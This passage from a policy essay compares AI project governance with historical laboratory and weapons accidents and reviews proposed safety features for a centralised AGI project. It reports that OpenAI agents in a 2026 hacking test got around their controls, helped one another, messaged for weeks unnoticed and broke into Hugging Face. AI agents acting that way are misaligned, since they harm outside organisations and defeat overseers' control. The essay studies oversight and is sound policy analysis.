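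The companies of 2026 disclosed far faster than the Soviet Union and about as fast as the CDC. According to the blogger Dubach, Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and published a technical reconstruction on 27 July. It could do so because it was a separate company with no reason to protect the attacker, whereas in Sverdlovsk the state that leaked the spores also held the hospital records. But people outside OpenAI heard nothing about the earlier breakouts for about ten weeks, from 7 May until Hugging Face's announcement, longer than the CDC's team leader kept quiet about the flu sample.

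OpenAI also corrected its account as the evidence changed, adding, for instance, that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that honest reporting includes dated corrections, and that changing the story silently would be the failure. This is a fair standard for a state laboratory too.

The outside investigation is harder to judge. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that study AI risks, produced 91 pages to OpenAI's 37. OpenAI had asked them to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. They could establish how the attack happened, but the public must rely on the company for an account of the two months of warning signs. The Energy Department's board on the burst waste drum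 was less independent, but it could trace the fault back two years and blame federal staff as well as the contractor's. An investigator's freedom to choose what to examine may matter as much as who employs them.

OpenAI and Anthropic announced the pauses themselves while competing with each other, so a race doesn't always keep a developer from pausing. Their decisions resemble the 2013 halt at Los Alamos, though a telephone call from Washington prompted the director there. Neither company had to answer to a body like the CDC, which could order a halt at Fort Detrick and decide when work resumed. OpenAI's August pause ended, and within a month another agent got around a restriction.

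### Secrecy, urgency and the military in an AI project

A government project would almost certainly be secret, because preventing theft is a main reason for having one. Aschenbrenner expects extreme vetting, constant monitoring and reduced freedom to leave. Some of these measures would protect the models, but they would also bring back the conditions in which Soviet scientists could not warn the laboratory next door or quit in protest. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that developers must keep a model's weights secret but should not hide the project that makes them, because outsiders' criticism improves the security design and openness calms rivals.

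Companies are secretive too. The public could not use or examine OpenAI's most troublesome model. But a company can't make it a crime for Hugging Face to publish what happened. A government can classify an incident, and might well do so if its own agents had broken into a foreign hospital.

The state has one advantage on urgency. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* points out that a single project could set one threshold for pausing without worrying that a less careful company would overtake it. The paper notes that Anthropic's 2024 safety policy let the company lower its own safeguards in that situation.

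But a government project would still have foreign rivals, and Aschenbrenner describes how they could affect safety decisions. He imagines officials considering whether ambiguous safety results justify delaying the next training run by three months, when they receive intelligence that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. The managers of the R-16, who also had a deadline and a rival, carried on with a leaking missile. Anyone who expects AI officials to choose better needs to explain what would be different.

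The Apollo programme had a rival and a deadline that President Kennedy had announced publicly. In January 1967, a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts. NASA's review board published a critical report within about three months, and no crew flew for more than a year and a half, yet Americans still reached the Moon before the deadline. An open programme could therefore stop in the middle of a race, which supports Chessen and Martell's choice of model, but openness did not prevent the fire. Stopping was also easier because a failed landing would have embarrassed the United States without exposing it to attack.

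The charge of military drift is a weaker argument against state ownership in particular, because private developers already work for the armed forces. A company like Anthropic can refuse military work, though, and a state-owned developer could not. The concern about accidents is that a military owner wants models that are good at attack, which do more damage if they escape. But a civilian company built agents with much the same ability, and they broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test meant to measure the danger.

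### Where the comparison with laboratories fails

The barriers that worked in a BSL-4 laboratory may give too much confidence when they have to contain something that can search for weak points. Engineers design containment rooms on the assumption that a pathogen won't do this. Anthrax spores drifted with the wind, but OpenAI's agents found ways around their controls and helped one another do it.

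A thief can also copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. The Army could compare its vials at Fort Detrick with its records, but a similar count of models would show nothing missing after such a theft. Officials could seal a salt mine or destroy the forgotten smallpox, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a stolen model. This strengthens the argument for state-level security, and it also means that a warning would be useful for perhaps hours after a theft.

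Harm can also spread quickly across borders. The farthest confirmed animal deaths from the Sverdlovsk leak were 50 km away. Hugging Face has users worldwide, and the Australian government did not help run the 2026 tests. National overseers are poorly suited to such cases. The Safety Board answers to Congress and inspects American sites, so it has no duty to respond to a foreign health service.

Compared with a laboratory accident, an AI accident would leave investigators less of some kinds of evidence and more of others. Hastings-Woodhouse observes that a nuclear inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but an inspector at a data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted computing from forbidden computing. The outsiders who reconstructed the Sverdlovsk accident had graves, tissue and airport weather records, none of which the military controlled.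 An AI developer may hold a far better record, including tens of thousands of the agents' messages, but outsiders can see it only if the developer or a court lets them.

The shortage of accident data is the most serious gap. Suppose a developer has finished 20 large training runs without a disaster, and each run carries the same unknown risk *p*. The chance of 20 safe runs is (1 − *p*)²⁰. If *p* were 10%, that chance would be about 12%, so the clean record can't rule out a risk that high. The chance falls below 5% only when *p* is above about 14%.

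Hastings-Woodhouse cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's requirement that reactor designs show less than one large core meltdown in 10,000 years. A developer would need about 30,000 runs without a disaster to demonstrate a risk of 1 in 10,000 per run from experience alone, at the same 5% level. Even the US Navy's 7,000 reactor-years without an accident would demonstrate a risk of only about 1 in 2,300 per reactor-year. Reactor engineers therefore calculate the risk from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable rates for the parts of an AI system.

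### Seven safety features and the accidents they might have prevented

Drawing on interviews with experts, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features that would make a centralised government AGI project safer. She takes no view on whether a government should centralise AGI development. Several of the features directly address failures in the laboratory record, while others have little precedent there.

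Technical staff would have to report at fixed intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list. The threshold for reporting would be well below the one for pausing. Urgent warnings would go straight to the president through something like CRITIC, an intelligence system that in its first year cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to under an hour. A list of reportable events might have cut short the CDC's seven weeks of silence over the flu sample, because the team leader would not have had to decide whether the event had to be reported. Staff could also take a disagreement to a panel, which would have to resolve it, and a representative could speak for them anonymously. The workers who worried about the waste drums needed such a panel, because managers heard their concerns and did nothing to resolve them.

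**Pausing.** Hastings-Woodhouse wants any member of the technical staff to be able to stop a training run at once, though only increasingly senior people could keep it stopped. That limit addresses the worry that a saboteur might pose as a cautious engineer. On the R-16's pad, such a rule would have let Iosifiyan stop the work rather than just take a cigarette break. But General Gerchik already had a duty to clear the pad, and he instead ordered a chair for the marshal. The aircraft carriers' rule worked because sailors used it and their superiors praised them for it. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the person who carries out a pause to have no contact with the model, in case the model talks them out of it, a precaution with no equivalent in the laboratory record.

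Her checkpoints would go further by requiring developers to make a safety case before each new stage, a structured argument with evidence that continuing is safe. A supermajority of a board would have to accept it. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the contractor Thiokol who opposed flying in effect had to prove that it was dangerous, whereas a safety case would have required the people who wanted to fly to show that it was safe.

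Hastings-Woodhouse takes the Safety Board as her starting point but proposes that Congress give the new board power to forbid training runs, which is closer to the authority of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Such a board could have closed the plutonium rooms at Los Alamos in 2011, after technicians lined up the rods for a photograph, instead of waiting two years for a director's decision. The Safety Board's later history suggests that vacancies could be a weak point. If every run needed the board's approval and a president left seats empty, either the project would stop or the government would change the law. Finding members would also be hard. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

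An audit team would look for holes in the safety work, and a risk team's only job would be to estimate the chance of disaster at each stage. Separating the people who estimate the risk from those who decide whether to take it would make it harder to bias the estimates. An auditor assigned to find flaws in Dugway's procedure might have asked whether its test could detect the few spores that survived, a question no one inside the programme asked for ten years.

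**Intelligence on rivals.** An office with no role in building AI would judge how close foreign competitors were, so that developers could not exaggerate the threat to justify more money or speed. The Manhattan Project raced against a German bomb that did not exist, and American officials later rushed to close a missile gap that largely favored the United States. Particular accidents are hard to tie to either mistake, so this feature addresses a cause of urgency more than a known cause of accidents.

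**Verification.** Scientists at one of the Energy Department's laboratories would develop ways to check whether other countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI, perhaps with controls built into the chips. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. If it had, the Soviet Union might have had to open or close Compound 19, and either could have prevented the 1979 leak. Soviet and American scientists jointly tested methods for monitoring nuclear explosions in 1988, while their governments were still adversaries. However, the Energy Department has been refusing documents to its own safety board, which makes it an awkward choice to host this work.

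The project would limit how much AI could speed up its own development, because people have to review the AI's work. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that research running 30 times faster could need at least 30 times as many hours of checking. Los Alamos had a mild form of this problem when it ran short of criticality engineers and had to delay some of its plutonium work. The agents of July 2026 are a more direct warning, because they had been exchanging messages for weeks before anyone understood what they were doing.

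Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that these rules would delay AGI, since nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more capable than today's. A government in a hurry would be tempted to relax the rules to avoid that delay. The Energy Department is currently reviewing criticality controls under pressure to make more plutonium pits, which is a reason to doubt that the government would resist.

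### Projects shared between countries

Some writers hope to avoid the faults of both companies and single governments by sharing the work among countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an allied public-private partnership under American leadership. A government racing alone may cut corners on safety, and so may the states racing to catch it. Allies with a clear lead would have less need to hurry, and the backing of several elected governments would give the project more legitimacy than a company has. Aschenbrenner also wanted a coalition of democracies, and his precedent was the Quebec Agreement, under which Britain and the United States worked together on the atomic bomb during the war. That agreement was secret, so no one outside the alliance could check the work.

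In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership of "bridge powers", middle-sized countries with strong researchers but too little computing power to compete alone. The partnership would not include the United States, which they estimate controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 15% for China and 5% for the European Union. They cite CERN and Airbus as precedents and expect researchers to join partly because the project would put responsible development first.

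Their design keeps CERN's shared costs but not its ban on military work. They expect the partnership to strengthen its members' armed forces, and they want quick decisions without the long search for consensus that has slowed earlier joint projects. They also warn that time to join the race is running out. Those choices might be necessary to reach the frontier. But CERN stayed civilian partly because its members had to agree, and it recovered slowly and carefully from its 2008 accident partly because nobody's security depended on when the collider restarted.

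Brundage's "CERN for AI" is closer to the original CERN. Companies and countries would pool their efforts in a civilian project, and would secure the chips and data centres before sharing their knowledge of how to make models more capable. Safety research would come next, and a large lead would give the project time to do it properly. He wants strong protection for whistleblowers, a thorough investigation of every security or integrity incident, and the power to replace leaders who mislead the public. He also wants to test dividing up technical secrets so that no single defector could take them all, but admits that too much division might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. Biopreparat divided its knowledge so thoroughly that its own scientists often did not know what they were working on.

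No multinational laboratory has handled anything as dangerous as these projects would, so CERN's good record is weak evidence of how they would cope with an escape. The clearest benefit of a multinational project would come after one, because members would have their own inspectors in the building and their own citizens at risk, and could write a deadline for warnings into the founding treaty.
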